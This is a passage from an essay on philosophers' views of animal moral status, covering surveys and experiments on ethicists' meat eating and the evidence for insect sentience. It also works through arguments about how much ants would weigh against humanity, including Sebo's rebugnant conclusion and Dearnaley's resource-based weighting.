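| They all reject eating meat, eggs and dairy in ordinary circumstances | 28% | 0% |

The 52% is everyone who didn't accept or lean towards omnivorism. The 28% consists of the vegans and the 9.9% who gave some other answer, such as that the question was unclear. The smallest possible share is always zero because every vegan in the survey could believe in a hierarchy.

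The assumption in the second row is too strong, because some people who accept equal consideration will have reconciled it with eating meat. But we can ask how many would need to have done so for premise 2 to be true. If nine in ten respondents accepted equal consideration, at least 38 of every 90 who did would also have to think that eating meat is ordinarily permissible, which is over two fifths. That is possible but would be surprising, given how many of the principle's best-known defenders use it to argue against eating meat.

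About 59% of the applied ethicists who gave a listed answer rejected omnivorism, so a consensus on equal consideration among these specialists would also require many of them to accept both the principle and eating meat. The survey is therefore moderately strong evidence against the claim that philosophers agree on equal consideration, but it doesn't show whether 10% or 50% of philosophers accept the principle.

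### A question that would settle it

No survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked philosophers in general about the moral status of animals. The closest is a survey of US bioethicists. Pierson (2024) reports in *Survey* that it covered trade-offs between human and animal welfare, among other topics, and that 824 of the 1,713 people the team contacted completed it. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), the journal article on the results, reports that bioethicists' general ethical commitments predicted their views on particular issues, and that those views differed from the US public's in important ways. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare these results with those of another survey. But bioethicists include many doctors and lawyers and mostly write about patients, so we can't infer moral philosophers' views from theirs.

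The economists Espinosa and Treich put a more direct question to a representative sample of 1,526 people in France (*Fairness Judgments About Animals*, 2025). They found strong support for counting animal welfare directly in public decisions, and significant support for giving it at least as much consideration as human welfare. Most French people eat meat, so some of these supporters presumably do too, which is another reason not to infer too much from the eating question. The result also suggests that a survey of philosophers should not use the phrase "equal consideration" without explaining it, because people could read it as meaning only that we should take animal welfare seriously.

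A better version would describe a case. Respondents could imagine that an adult human and a hen are in pain, that the two pains are equally intense and will last equally long, and that relieving either one would affect nobody else. PhilPapers could then ask:

1. Is there a reason to relieve the hen's pain for her own sake?
2. If you can relieve only one of the pains, is there more reason to relieve the human's, more reason to relieve the hen's, or equal reason?
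3. If you can instead save only one of their lives, is there more reason to save the human, more reason to save the hen, or equal reason?
4. Is there any number of hens that you should save instead of the one human?

Singer would answer yes to the first question, "equal" to the second, on pain, and "the human" to the third, on death. Kagan would answer "the human" to both the second and the third. If Regan counted hens as subjects of a life, he would agree with Singer on the first three questions and answer no to the fourth. Only someone who answered "equal" on both pain and death would come close to giving each individual equal weight.

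People who choose the human in the second question should also say how much worse the hen's pain would have to be for the reasons to be equal. Otherwise, we couldn't tell McMahan, who gives animal pain only slightly less weight, from someone who thinks animal pain hardly matters. PhilPapers could then repeat the questions about an ant, asking respondents to assume it is sentient so that doubts about insect minds don't affect the answers.

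The order of the questions would need to vary, because it can affect the answers. In the 2020 survey, among respondents who chose one of the two listed answers, the share who would turn the trolley was 78% or 89%, depending on whether they had already seen the footbridge case. Similarly, someone who has just said that a human life matters more than a hen's might answer the question about pain differently. The sample should also include enough specialists in normative and applied ethics to report their answers separately, since they are the people Dearnaley had heard about.

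## What ethics professors think about eating animals, and whether argument changes minds

In early 2009, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors at universities in five US states what they thought of eating meat, and then what they had eaten for dinner. Of the 980 people they contacted, 58% replied. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compares the answers of 198 ethicists with those of 208 philosophers who work on other subjects and 167 professors in other departments.

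The professors rated various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", with "morally neutral" in the middle. One item was "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork". The question covered only mammals because some people see an important moral difference between mammals and other animals. We therefore can't tell from the answers what anyone thought about hens or ants.

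| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Average rating (5 is neutral) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with mammal meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Reported eating no mammal meat | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Most ethicists thought eating mammals was bad, but few thought it was very bad. Their average rating was halfway between neutral and "somewhat morally bad". Only 12 people across all three groups gave eating mammals the lowest possible rating, while 76% gave that rating to stealing $1,000 from a house where you are a guest.

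This is some evidence against premise 2. If you accept equal consideration and think buying pork helps keep pigs on crowded farms, it would be odd to call regularly eating pork only a little bad and the theft far worse. However, the question didn't mention factory farms, and some respondents may have doubted that their own purchases made any difference.

The sample was better than most. Schwitzgebel and Rust could compare the people who replied with those who didn't, using voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. Among philosophers, 68% of those who replied were members, against 52% of those who didn't. Respondents in general also voted slightly more often. Women were more likely than men both to reply and to condemn eating meat, so the overall share of respondents who condemned it may be a little high.

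Nobody can make such checks on the poll about eating meat that the philosophy blog Leiter Reports ran in 2012. Readers chose whether to vote, and vegetarians may well have been keener to do so. More votes wouldn't have fixed this, because they would also have come from readers who chose to vote.

### What professors believed and what they ate

Sixty percent of ethicists called eating mammals bad. Of those, 27% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, which is about one in six of all ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust found similar results on other issues, such as giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and concluded that ethicists don't behave better on average than other professors.

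The evidence on whether ethicists eat less meat is less clear. The question about dinner covered only one meal per person. Ethicists were 8 percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten mammal meat at that meal, but with samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 18 points less likely to 2 points more likely. Ethicists also reported fewer meat meals per week and were twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to report eating none.

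The researchers had good reason to trust the question about dinner more, since it is harder to fudge. Someone who eats mammal meat at only one meal a week should have at most a one-in-seven chance of having eaten it at their last dinner, yet 21% of the people who claimed to eat this little had done so. But all three groups seemed to understate their consumption to about the same degree, so underreporting doesn't explain why ethicists reported eating less.

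Ethicists' beliefs about eating meat were also connected to what they ate. Among those who didn't think eating mammals was bad, 52% had eaten mammal meat at their last dinner, almost twice the share among those who thought it was bad. None of the 12 people who gave the lowest rating had eaten any at theirs. Either could influence the other, since people who enjoy meat have a motive to decide that eating it is harmless.

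The link between opinion and behaviour was weakest where opinion was most one-sided. Of 27 female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 22 thought eating mammals was bad, compared with 3 of 41 men outside philosophy born before 1960. Yet 38% of these women had eaten mammal meat at their last dinner, about the same as everyone else. The groups are too small to show much more than that people can share a strong consensus and still behave fairly ordinarily.

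Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey nearly a decade later with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues ethicists again behaved no better than other professors, but meat was an exception. Sneddon (2020) reports that 24% of ethicists in this survey had eaten mammal meat at their last meal, compared with 40% of other philosophers and 39% of other professors. Thirty percent of ethicists never ate mammal meat, which was close to the American figure.

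Schönegger and Wagner suggested that giving up meat is a fairly easy way to do a lot of good. Sneddon considered a dozen psychological explanations and found three plausible, including how much people think they would lose by changing and how they sort themselves and others into social groups. It's also possible that ethicists in both places eat somewhat less meat than their colleagues, and that the American survey, which covered only one dinner, missed the difference by chance.

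### Study or selection

The PhilPapers survey couldn't show whether studying ethics leads people to oppose eating meat. This matters because if the arguments persuaded ethicists, their agreement is some evidence that the arguments are good, or at least convincing. Their agreement mainly reflects who becomes an ethicist if they already held the view before they studied ethics.

Neither age nor gender explains the gap between the groups. The groups didn't differ in age. Women condemned eating meat more often than men, but there were more women among the professors outside philosophy than among the philosophers, so gender would have narrowed the gap. Among men alone, 50% of ethicists, 39% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors thought eating mammals was bad.

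The largest gap in these figures is also between philosophers in general and everyone else. Study could still explain this gap, because even a specialist in logic may have met Singer's arguments as a student or taught them in an introductory course. The gap could also come from whatever attracts people to philosophy, such as a willingness to take unpopular conclusions seriously.

Schwitzgebel and Rust detected no difference in views on meat between applied ethicists and ethicists who work on abstract questions such as whether there are any moral truths. If studying arguments about animals were the main cause, we would expect applied ethicists to condemn meat more often, because they are the most likely to teach those arguments. (The gap in the PhilPapers survey was between applied ethicists and all other philosophers, not just other ethicists.) Consequentialists weren't more likely than deontologists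 or virtue ethicists to condemn meat either, despite Singer's influence. But only 14% of the philosophers were consequentialists, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Teaching the argument to students

A better way to separate the effect of studying ethics from differences in who chooses to study it is to teach the arguments to people who haven't chosen to study them. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer did this in 2017 with 1,332 students in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Cokelet and Singer had both taught the ethics of eating meat and expected students to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel, whose survey had made him doubtful, predicted no detectable effect on students' purchases.

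For one week, half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the other half studied charity. The meat groups read James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", which argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the enormous suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video of factory-farm footage. The charity groups read an article by Singer about giving to the poor. About a week later, the researchers sent all the students an anonymous questionnaire. They also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

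In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) repeated the experiment with 730 students who took courses in autumn 2019. This time every student studied the ethics of eating meat, and the researchers compared their purchases with those of students who weren't taking the courses.

| | 2017 courses | 2019 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 29% in charity groups, 43% in meat groups | 37% before teaching, 54% after |
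| Larger purchases containing meat, students taught about meat | 52% before, 45% after | 51% before, 42% after |
| Larger purchases containing meat, comparison students | 52% before, 52% after | no change |
| Students with receipts | 495 | 113 taught, 226 for comparison |

Larger purchases are those of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals than snacks. The share of all purchases that included meat fell from 28% to 25% in 2017 and from 30% to 23% in 2019.

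The first experiment had several weaknesses. The graduate students who led the discussions chose which topic to teach, and they knew what the researchers were testing. More than half of them were vegetarians, and vegetarians led every group on meat. The researchers could assign students to groups almost at random in the spring but not in the autumn. They also hadn't planned to use the receipts, which they obtained later. Their original measure was a $10 meal voucher, but few students redeemed theirs, and the results showed no effect.

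In *Scientific American*, the psychologist Nina Strohminger said she wanted the effect to be real but couldn't rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She found it hard to believe that one day in class could do so much. Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most, because students met vegetarians who made the diet seem achievable. He thought that the video probably came next and that rational argument mattered least. His co-authors thought reason might have played a larger part.

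The second experiment tested some of these ideas. Schwitzgebel and colleagues planned the main analysis in advance, used instructors with different diets, and showed a film from factory farms to only half of the groups. Students who saw the film were no more likely than the others to call factory-farmed meat unethical or to pledge to avoid it for 24 hours. Overall, 39% of students made the pledge. The film may have had a larger effect on purchases, but the sample was too small to be sure. The film therefore wasn't needed to change opinions, but it is still hard to separate the effect of the argument from that of the discussion around it.

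The effects may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at Occidental College in which economists gave half of 215 students a talk about meat, health and the climate. Among students who heard the talk, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. But in 2023, after following purchases for three years, the same economists reported a lasting reduction. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from collecting the long-term data they wanted.

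Schwitzgebel had expected no change in purchases because ethics professors seemed to eat as much meat as anyone else, but the experiment and the survey may not conflict. In the experiment, meat's share of the larger purchases fell by 7 percentage points in 2017. In the survey, the rate of meat eating was 8 points lower among ethicists than among professors in other fields, but the sample was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. The experiment could detect a similar difference because it covered 13,642 purchases.

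A single lesson changed students' opinions by 14 and 17 points, while the gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy was 41 points, so study could explain a good part of the gap. But we can't estimate the effect of a hundred lessons by multiplying the effect of one, and the researchers chose eating meat partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unstable. Many of the graduate students were vegetarians, which shows that philosophers differ from other people well before they become professors, and this fits either explanation.

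Even if argument explains all of it, Rachels's conclusion doesn't depend on premise 2, since people who believe in a hierarchy can also reject factory farming. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they chose this topic because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that it would be better for North Americans to eat less factory-farmed meat. One of the philosophers they cite, Roger Scruton, defended fox hunting and denied that animals have rights.

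### The order of the cases

Changing students' minds also doesn't show that the new opinion is better supported. No group read an article in defence of eating meat, and a good one might have moved students just as far in the other direction. Philosophers would usually say they are better than first-year students at telling a good argument from a merely persuasive one. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested part of this claim by varying the order in which people read a set of cases, which is clearly not a reason for or against anything.

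*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) describes an experiment in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged several pairs of moral dilemmas, including versions of the runaway trolley and the footbridge. People who have just refused to push a man to his death may be reluctant to turn the trolley, since one person dies to save five in both cases. People who read about the trolley first usually approve of turning it, then treat the footbridge as different. The order of the dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of the comparison groups.

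After philosophers had read all the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about general principles, such as whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. By then everyone had the same information, but the principles they endorsed still depended on the order in which they had read the cases. A philosopher could reply that the footbridge case is a useful reminder of what is wrong with using people, so it is reasonable for it to affect the next answer. That might explain why people judge the trolley differently when they read it second, but it doesn't explain why the order affected which principles they endorsed after reading every case.

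In a second experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a settled opinion, were affected as much as the rest.

Defenders of expertise can still say that a short pause during an online questionnaire is very different from the months a philosopher spends on a paper, with colleagues and referees looking for mistakes. That seems right, and it suggests that we should trust published arguments more than quick answers. But surveys collect quick answers, so this defense is less helpful to anyone who wants to use surveys to establish what philosophers agree on.

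These results and the teaching experiments make it hard to infer much from an expert's opinion alone. A philosopher may reject meat because of a sound argument, because friends in graduate school were vegetarians, or because of which examples came first in the course, and could give the same answer on a questionnaire in each case. Before using ethicists' agreement as evidence, we would want to know that they had considered the opposing arguments and that their answers stayed the same when the question was presented differently.

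Some of philosophers' answers would probably stay the same regardless of the order in which they read the examples. In the PhilPapers survey, for instance, a large majority would turn the trolley whichever case they had seen first. Similarly, the order of examples is unlikely to change most philosophers' minds about whether a dog's agony matters. Their answers may be less stable on the harder question of how much it matters compared with a person's. Singer's comparison with racism makes unequal weights look like a prejudice, but a reader who started with Regan's lifeboat might find equal consideration less obvious. Researchers could test this by giving philosophers both examples in different orders and then asking whether equal pains count equally.

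## Whether insects are sentient, and what their numbers would imply

Premise 4 is that insects are sentient. In its 2020 survey, PhilPapers asked philosophers a closely related question: "for which groups are some members conscious?" The 1,092 respondents could accept or reject each group separately.

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.2% | 0.2% |
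| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |

Slightly more philosophers rejected the view that flies are conscious than accepted it, and about 27% did neither. Nearly 5% didn't accept that adult humans are conscious, but hardly any of them rejected it either, so a few probably objected to the question itself.

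Being conscious differs from being sentient, as Mogensen's example of the creature on the sea floor showed. A fly could be conscious without being sentient if it saw things but never minded anything. Anyone who thinks flies are sentient must also think they are conscious, so the share who think them sentient should be no higher than 34.5%.

On the other hand, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that flies are conscious would probably lean against fly consciousness in a survey. If we weight interests by the probability of sentience, as Moret proposed, that person should still give flies' interests some weight. The PhilPapers survey also had no question about ants or bees, and much of the recent evidence about insects comes from bees.

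### How insects respond to injury

Insects have specialised nerve cells that fire when heat or pressure becomes dangerous. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, distinguish pain, an unpleasant feeling, from nociception, the unconscious process of detecting and avoiding harm. When you touch a hot pan, you usually pull your hand away before it starts to hurt. An insect might have this kind of reflex without ever feeling pain. Since insects can't tell us whether they feel pain, researchers look for behaviour that would be hard to explain by reflexes alone.

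One example is tending a wound. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched bees on one antenna with a hot probe, and the bees groomed that antenna more than the other. The researchers used a list of eight criteria for pain, four of which had already been met by the group that includes bees, wasps and ants. These insects have nerve cells that detect damage and brain regions that combine information from different senses. They also learn from bad experiences, and they will put up with some harm for a large enough reward. Self-protection was the fifth criterion met, and meeting five counts as strong evidence for pain.

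*Honeybee Sentience*, a review written with European animal welfare policy in mind, is more cautious. It treats prolonged grooming of wounds as a protective reflex, which is not conclusive evidence that a bee feels anything. The bumblebee researchers reply that the behaviour they saw requires the brain. That rules out the simplest kind of reflex, but human brains also do many things unconsciously, and the researchers agree that no behaviour can make us certain that bees are sentient.

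The most direct evidence about ants comes from *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, a study of the black garden ant. Allodynia is reacting to a harmless touch as though it hurt, and hyperalgesia is reacting more strongly than usual to something harmful. People with chronic pain often have both. But an injury can make nerves more sensitive without the animal feeling anything, so these reactions make pain in ants more likely but don't establish it.

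*Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reviews six behavioural signs of pain, such as limping and rubbing an injury, and finds some evidence in insects for each, but no evidence that injured insects prefer painkillers. If an insect sought out a painkiller only when it was hurt, it would be much harder to deny that it wanted relief. The review also combines results from many species, so its findings do not mean that any one species shows all six signs.

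### Optimistic bees and defeated crickets

Other researchers have looked for something like emotions. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe a test of whether bumblebees respond optimistically to an ambiguous signal. The bees learned that a blue target on the left offered sugar water and a green target on the right did not. The researchers then showed them a turquoise target in the middle. Bees that had just received a tiny, unexpected drop of sugar water flew to the turquoise target sooner than the others, as if they expected more from it.

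A sceptic could say that the sugar only made these bees more motivated. Chittka and colleagues answer that motivation is itself a mental state. I don't think this reply settles much, because a sceptic can use "motivation" to mean a change in the bee's brain that makes it fly sooner, whether or not the bee feels anything. Chittka and colleagues also cite more recent work that tried to separate these explanations and still favoured an emotion-like bias.

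Bumblebees also roll small balls around for long periods, and keep coming back to them, without getting any food. Young bees do it more than older ones, as with play in vertebrates. Male crickets that repeatedly lose fights enter a long-lasting state that resembles depression, and drugs that act on serotonin make them more resilient.

Some behaviour that looks like misery doesn't require a mind. Animals given repeated shocks they can't escape often stop trying, even when escape later becomes possible. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. It looks a lot like despair, but experimenters have produced it in headless cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues, who mention this finding, conclude that we can't be certain insects are conscious, but that the evidence from many different experiments makes it increasingly probable.

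### What "a realistic possibility" means

In the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), a group of scientists and philosophers stated that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in many invertebrates, including insects. Birch takes a similar position in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain, Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people identify risks to the animal and design precautions. He thinks all adult insects qualify.

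Birch gives most weight to signs that an animal compares risks and opportunities. Hermit crabs weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. A crab can't directly sense how good its shell is compared with others, so Birch thinks it must somehow represent what it stands to lose. For insects he also relies on the central complex, a part of the brain that he compares to the vertebrate midbrain. It isn't fully developed in larvae, so he classes them only as priorities for further research.

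Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt both kinds of evidence. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and people constantly make small adjustments to keep their balance, apparently without consciousness in either case. And according to several leading theories, consciousness depends on how parts of a brain are connected, not on whether it has a particular region. Birch admits that the decision about insects is a judgement call and that another panel of experts could easily disagree.

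I think premise 4 is too strong, because the evidence supports only a serious possibility that insects are sentient. But Dearnaley's argument can still work with a weaker premise. If there is a one-in-ten chance that ants are sentient, someone who adds up expected welfare will give 20 quadrillion ants as much weight as 2 quadrillion ants that are certainly sentient.

### Ants against people

Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* that there are about 20 quadrillion ants. They gathered 489 studies in which researchers had counted ants, mostly on the ground and some in trees. From samples of leaf litter, they worked out how many ants live on each square metre of rainforest, savanna and other habitats, then multiplied by the area of each habitat. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground. Adding ants in trees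 and those that stay in their nests brought the total to 19.8 quadrillion, plus or minus 5 quadrillion.

The total depends heavily on what share of ants stay in the nest, and Schultheiss and colleagues aren't sure how representative their figures for this are. They also left out young ants and those that live entirely underground, so the true number is probably higher. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, write that the number of ants had been surprisingly uncertain and call the new estimate a great improvement. The remaining uncertainty makes little difference here, because there are about 2.5 million ants for each of the world's 8 billion people, and even a total of 15 quadrillion would mean almost 2 million per person.

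If each ant had 1/2,500,000 of a person's moral weight, all ants together would count as much as humanity. At any higher weight, they would count for more.

Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges for three farmed insects as well as for pigs and chickens. With the human range set at 1, its median estimates were 0.071 for honeybees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. It didn't estimate a range for ants. These figures already include a discount for the chance that the animal isn't sentient, so applying another would count that chance twice.

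Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use a much lower figure as an illustration. They suppose insects have a 10% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a millionth of a person's capacity for good and bad experiences. The table gives the ants' total weight under each assumption.

| Assumption | Weight of one ant (person = 1) | Weight of all ants (humanity = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per individual | 1 | 2,500,000 |
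| Equal weight, 10% chance of sentience | 0.1 | 250,000 |
| Same range as a honeybee | 0.071 | 180,000 |
| Same range as a black soldier fly | 0.013 | 32,500 |
| Same range as a silkworm | 0.002 | 5,000 |
| A millionth of the human range, certainly sentient | 0.000001 | 2.5 |
| A millionth of the human range, 10% chance of sentience | 0.0000001 | 0.25 |

People outweigh ants only in the last row. Doubts about sentience alone don't produce that result, because someone who gives each sentient individual equal weight would have to put the chance that ants are sentient below one in 2.5 million. Discounting the silkworm figure a second time, by 90%, would be a mistake, but even then ants would count 500 times as much as humanity. These comparisons measure how much each population can feel at any one moment. To compare deaths, we would also have to account for most ants' much shorter lives.

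The result therefore depends mostly on the welfare range, which nobody can reliably measure in an insect. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for silkworms is 2,000 times the illustrative millionth, partly because the researchers looked for traits that might indicate feeling, and even a simple insect has some of them. If welfare ranges were instead proportional to the number of connections between brain cells, an ant's would be about a millionth of a person's, since Dearnaley estimates that an ant has roughly 100 million connections and a person 100 trillion.

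Sebo (2023) also assumes in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* that larger brains tend to bring a greater capacity for welfare, but he doubts that this capacity simply follows the number of neurons. Many of a person's extra brain cells serve functions such as memory and language, and a better memory doesn't seem to make a loud noise hurt more. But this doesn't give a specific figure for ants. At the 5th percentile of Rethink Priorities' estimates, the welfare range for all three insects is zero.

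Ants are only a small fraction of all insects, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong number at about 10 billion billion. With the weight in the last row of the table, insects would count for more than a hundred times as much as humanity. That estimate of their number may be too high. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) find about that many arthropods, the wider group that includes insects and spiders, in soil. But about 95% of these are mites, which are not insects, and springtails, which most biologists no longer count as insects. With an older estimate of a billion billion insects and the same weight, insects would still count for about 12 times as much as humanity.

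Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. With the lowest weight in the table, the colony can feel exactly as much at any moment as your neighbour. If ants have the range of silkworms, it can feel as much as 20,000 neighbours. Being careful doesn't settle what to do, because the cautious choice is to save the ants if you are mainly afraid of ignoring enormous suffering, but to save your neighbour if you are mainly afraid of letting a person die for creatures that may feel nothing.

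### Sebo's rebugnant conclusion

Sebo doesn't think philosophers should dismiss such results. He starts from what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose we can create either a million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. The larger population seems better, because it has nearly twice as much pleasure and everyone is almost as happy. We can then double the population again and take away one more unit each. If we keep going, we reach a vast population with far more total pleasure than the first, even though each person has only one unit. Many people can't believe this is the best outcome.

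Sebo asks us to put ants in the last population. If ants would experience more pleasure in total than humans, and we had to choose between the two populations, classical utilitarians should choose the ants. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion. It depends on three parts of classical utilitarianism:

1. Only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse.
2. A world is better if it contains more pleasure and less pain in total.
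3. We ought to bring about the best world we can.

Someone who rejects any of these can try to avoid the conclusion. For example, if friendship and knowledge also make a life go well, ants' and humans' lives may not be comparable on a single scale. Sebo prefers to accept the conclusion in theory. He points out that people are self-interested, favour their own species, and have trouble grasping large numbers, so we should expect to find the conclusion implausible even if it is true.

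He thinks utilitarians can usually avoid it in practice, for now. We know far more about how to give good lives to humans than to insects. People also need to survive to look after other beings in the distant future. And many insects have enormous numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so the average insect's life might contain more suffering than enjoyment. If so, creating more insects would make the world worse.

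This last possibility rules out replacing people with ants, but it doesn't make the ants less important. If 20 quadrillion ants have bad lives, preventing their suffering could matter more than anything we do for people. Sebo thinks we should consider insects much more than we do, for instance when deciding about farming or deforestation. He also thinks the practical reasons for putting people first will weaken as we learn how to help insects.

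Sebo gives climate change as an example. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so a hotter world might contain more of them. If their lives were good on balance, a utilitarian might have to call climate change an improvement in the short term. Sebo answers that it might still be bad because it makes human extinction more likely, and so threatens the much larger number of good lives that people could create later. He admits that this reply avoids one strange conclusion by relying on another.

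Sebo also considers nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, which are far less likely to be sentient than insects but exist in enormous numbers. However unlikely it is that they feel anything, a large enough population could have more expected welfare than all larger animals put together. He calls this Pascal's bugging, after a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In Sebo's version of that problem, a mugger asks you for $10, promises to come back with a larger sum, and keeps raising the offer. If you simply multiply probabilities by payoffs, some promise will be large enough that you should pay him.

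Sebo's more recent book, *The Moral Circle* (2025), also considers equal weight per individual. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he thinks there is some chance that the best possible ant life matters as much as the best possible elephant life, provided both animals matter morally. This is not the same as believing it, but even a small chance could have large effects. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this view is right and a 10% chance that ants are sentient. Multiplying these gives each ant at least a thousandth of a person's weight, and all ants together 2,500 times humanity's. Many philosophers would object that we can't multiply and add in this way because different moral theories don't measure value on a common scale.

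The two reviewers disagree about what follows. One is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather give up or qualify any principle that implies this.

### Dearnaley's argument about resources

Sebo compares whole populations. Dearnaley's argument in *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* is about what each individual costs, and it relies on his estimate that a person needs ten million times the resources of an ant. The argument can be set out like this:

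1. Resources are limited, and we ought to use them to produce as much welfare as possible.
2. The resources that support one person could support ten million ants.
3. Ten million happy ants have more weight than one happy person.

Therefore we ought to use the resources for ants.

The third step is true if an ant has more than a ten-millionth of a person's weight. If ants have the same welfare range as silkworms, the ants that one person's resources could support would together count as much as 20,000 people. Dearnaley concludes that almost no people would be left, or perhaps about a hundred if the rules forbade extinction. Something smaller could replace the ants for the same reason.

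He considers basing weight on intelligence instead. The abilities of artificial neural networks tend to grow with the logarithm of their size, so he tries giving each animal a weight equal to the logarithm of its number of brain connections. A person gets 14 and an ant gets 8, but the combined weight of all ants is still more than a million times that of all humans.

Dearnaley thinks the only stable solution is to make each creature's moral weight proportional to the resources it needs. An ant would then get a ten-millionth of a person's moral weight. If each person received a million dollars' worth of care a year, each ant would receive ten cents' worth. Care would cost $2 quadrillion a year for all the ants and $8 quadrillion for all the people, and replacing either with the other would gain nothing.

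Real body weights give a similar result for ants, since Schultheiss and colleagues estimate that all ants together weigh about a fifth as much as all people. But Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that all land arthropods weigh about as much as people and their livestock combined. Insects and their relatives could therefore still count for more than people in total. Dearnaley's rule only removes the reason to replace one kind of creature with another.

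He says this rule is a fudge factor that he chose to get the outcome he wanted. It's hard to see why an animal's pain should matter more because the animal eats more. If two people felt the same pain but one needed twice as much food, nobody would say that person's pain mattered twice as much. The rule would also need constant adjustment, because how hard it is to support each species would change whenever resources became scarcer or easier to obtain.

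Dearnaley's argument does show that small animals don't necessarily produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources. If capacity for welfare falls faster than resource needs as animals get smaller, larger animals produce more. Sebo also allows for this, and thinks the best future population might consist of a few very large beings. Either way, it would be a coincidence if the most efficient creature were exactly our size.

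Dearnaley eventually gives up on weighting animals by a formula. He would instead let them matter to the extent that people care about them, which he thinks explains why kittens get more protection than ants. This is close to Kant's view of animals and faces the same objection, that cruelty to a cat wrongs the cat itself.

### Ways to resist the arithmetic

Many philosophers would reject the calculation, partly because they don't think small harms to many individuals can add up to outweigh a great harm to one. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Most people think we should rescue him now, however many viewers there are.

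Some philosophers take a middle position and add up harms only when each is serious enough to compare with the harm on the other side. On this view, enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. If each ant feels a millionth of what a person can feel, then no number of ants could outweigh a person's death, because even an ant's worst agony would be much milder than a headache. But if ants are like honeybees and have 7% of a person's range, they could have pains that a person would find hard to ignore, and it isn't obvious that these are too trivial to count.

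The middle position also has a general difficulty. If enough lost legs outweigh a death, enough lost fingers outweigh a lost leg, and so on through milder and milder harms, then it seems that enough headaches outweigh a death after all. Defenders have to deny that we can link the comparisons in this way. This denial is a real weakness, but some people will find it easier to accept than letting a person die for ants.

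A steep enough hierarchy of moral status could also keep the ants' interests from outweighing humanity's. If ants have the welfare range of silkworms, each ant's interests would have to count for less than a five-thousandth as much as a person's equal interests. If they have the welfare range of honeybees, the threshold falls to about one in 180,000. Kagan puts insects on the lowest level of his tentative ranking but doesn't give them a number. A multiplier of one hundredth, as in the invented example of the person, the hen and the ant, would be far too large.

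Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Most of us wouldn't give the mugger $10 no matter what he promised, and we might treat the sentience of microbes in the same way. This may deal with Pascal's bugging but not with ants, because a 10% chance isn't tiny, and over a third of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question thought that some flies are conscious. It is also hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. If a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, they will kill one person on average.

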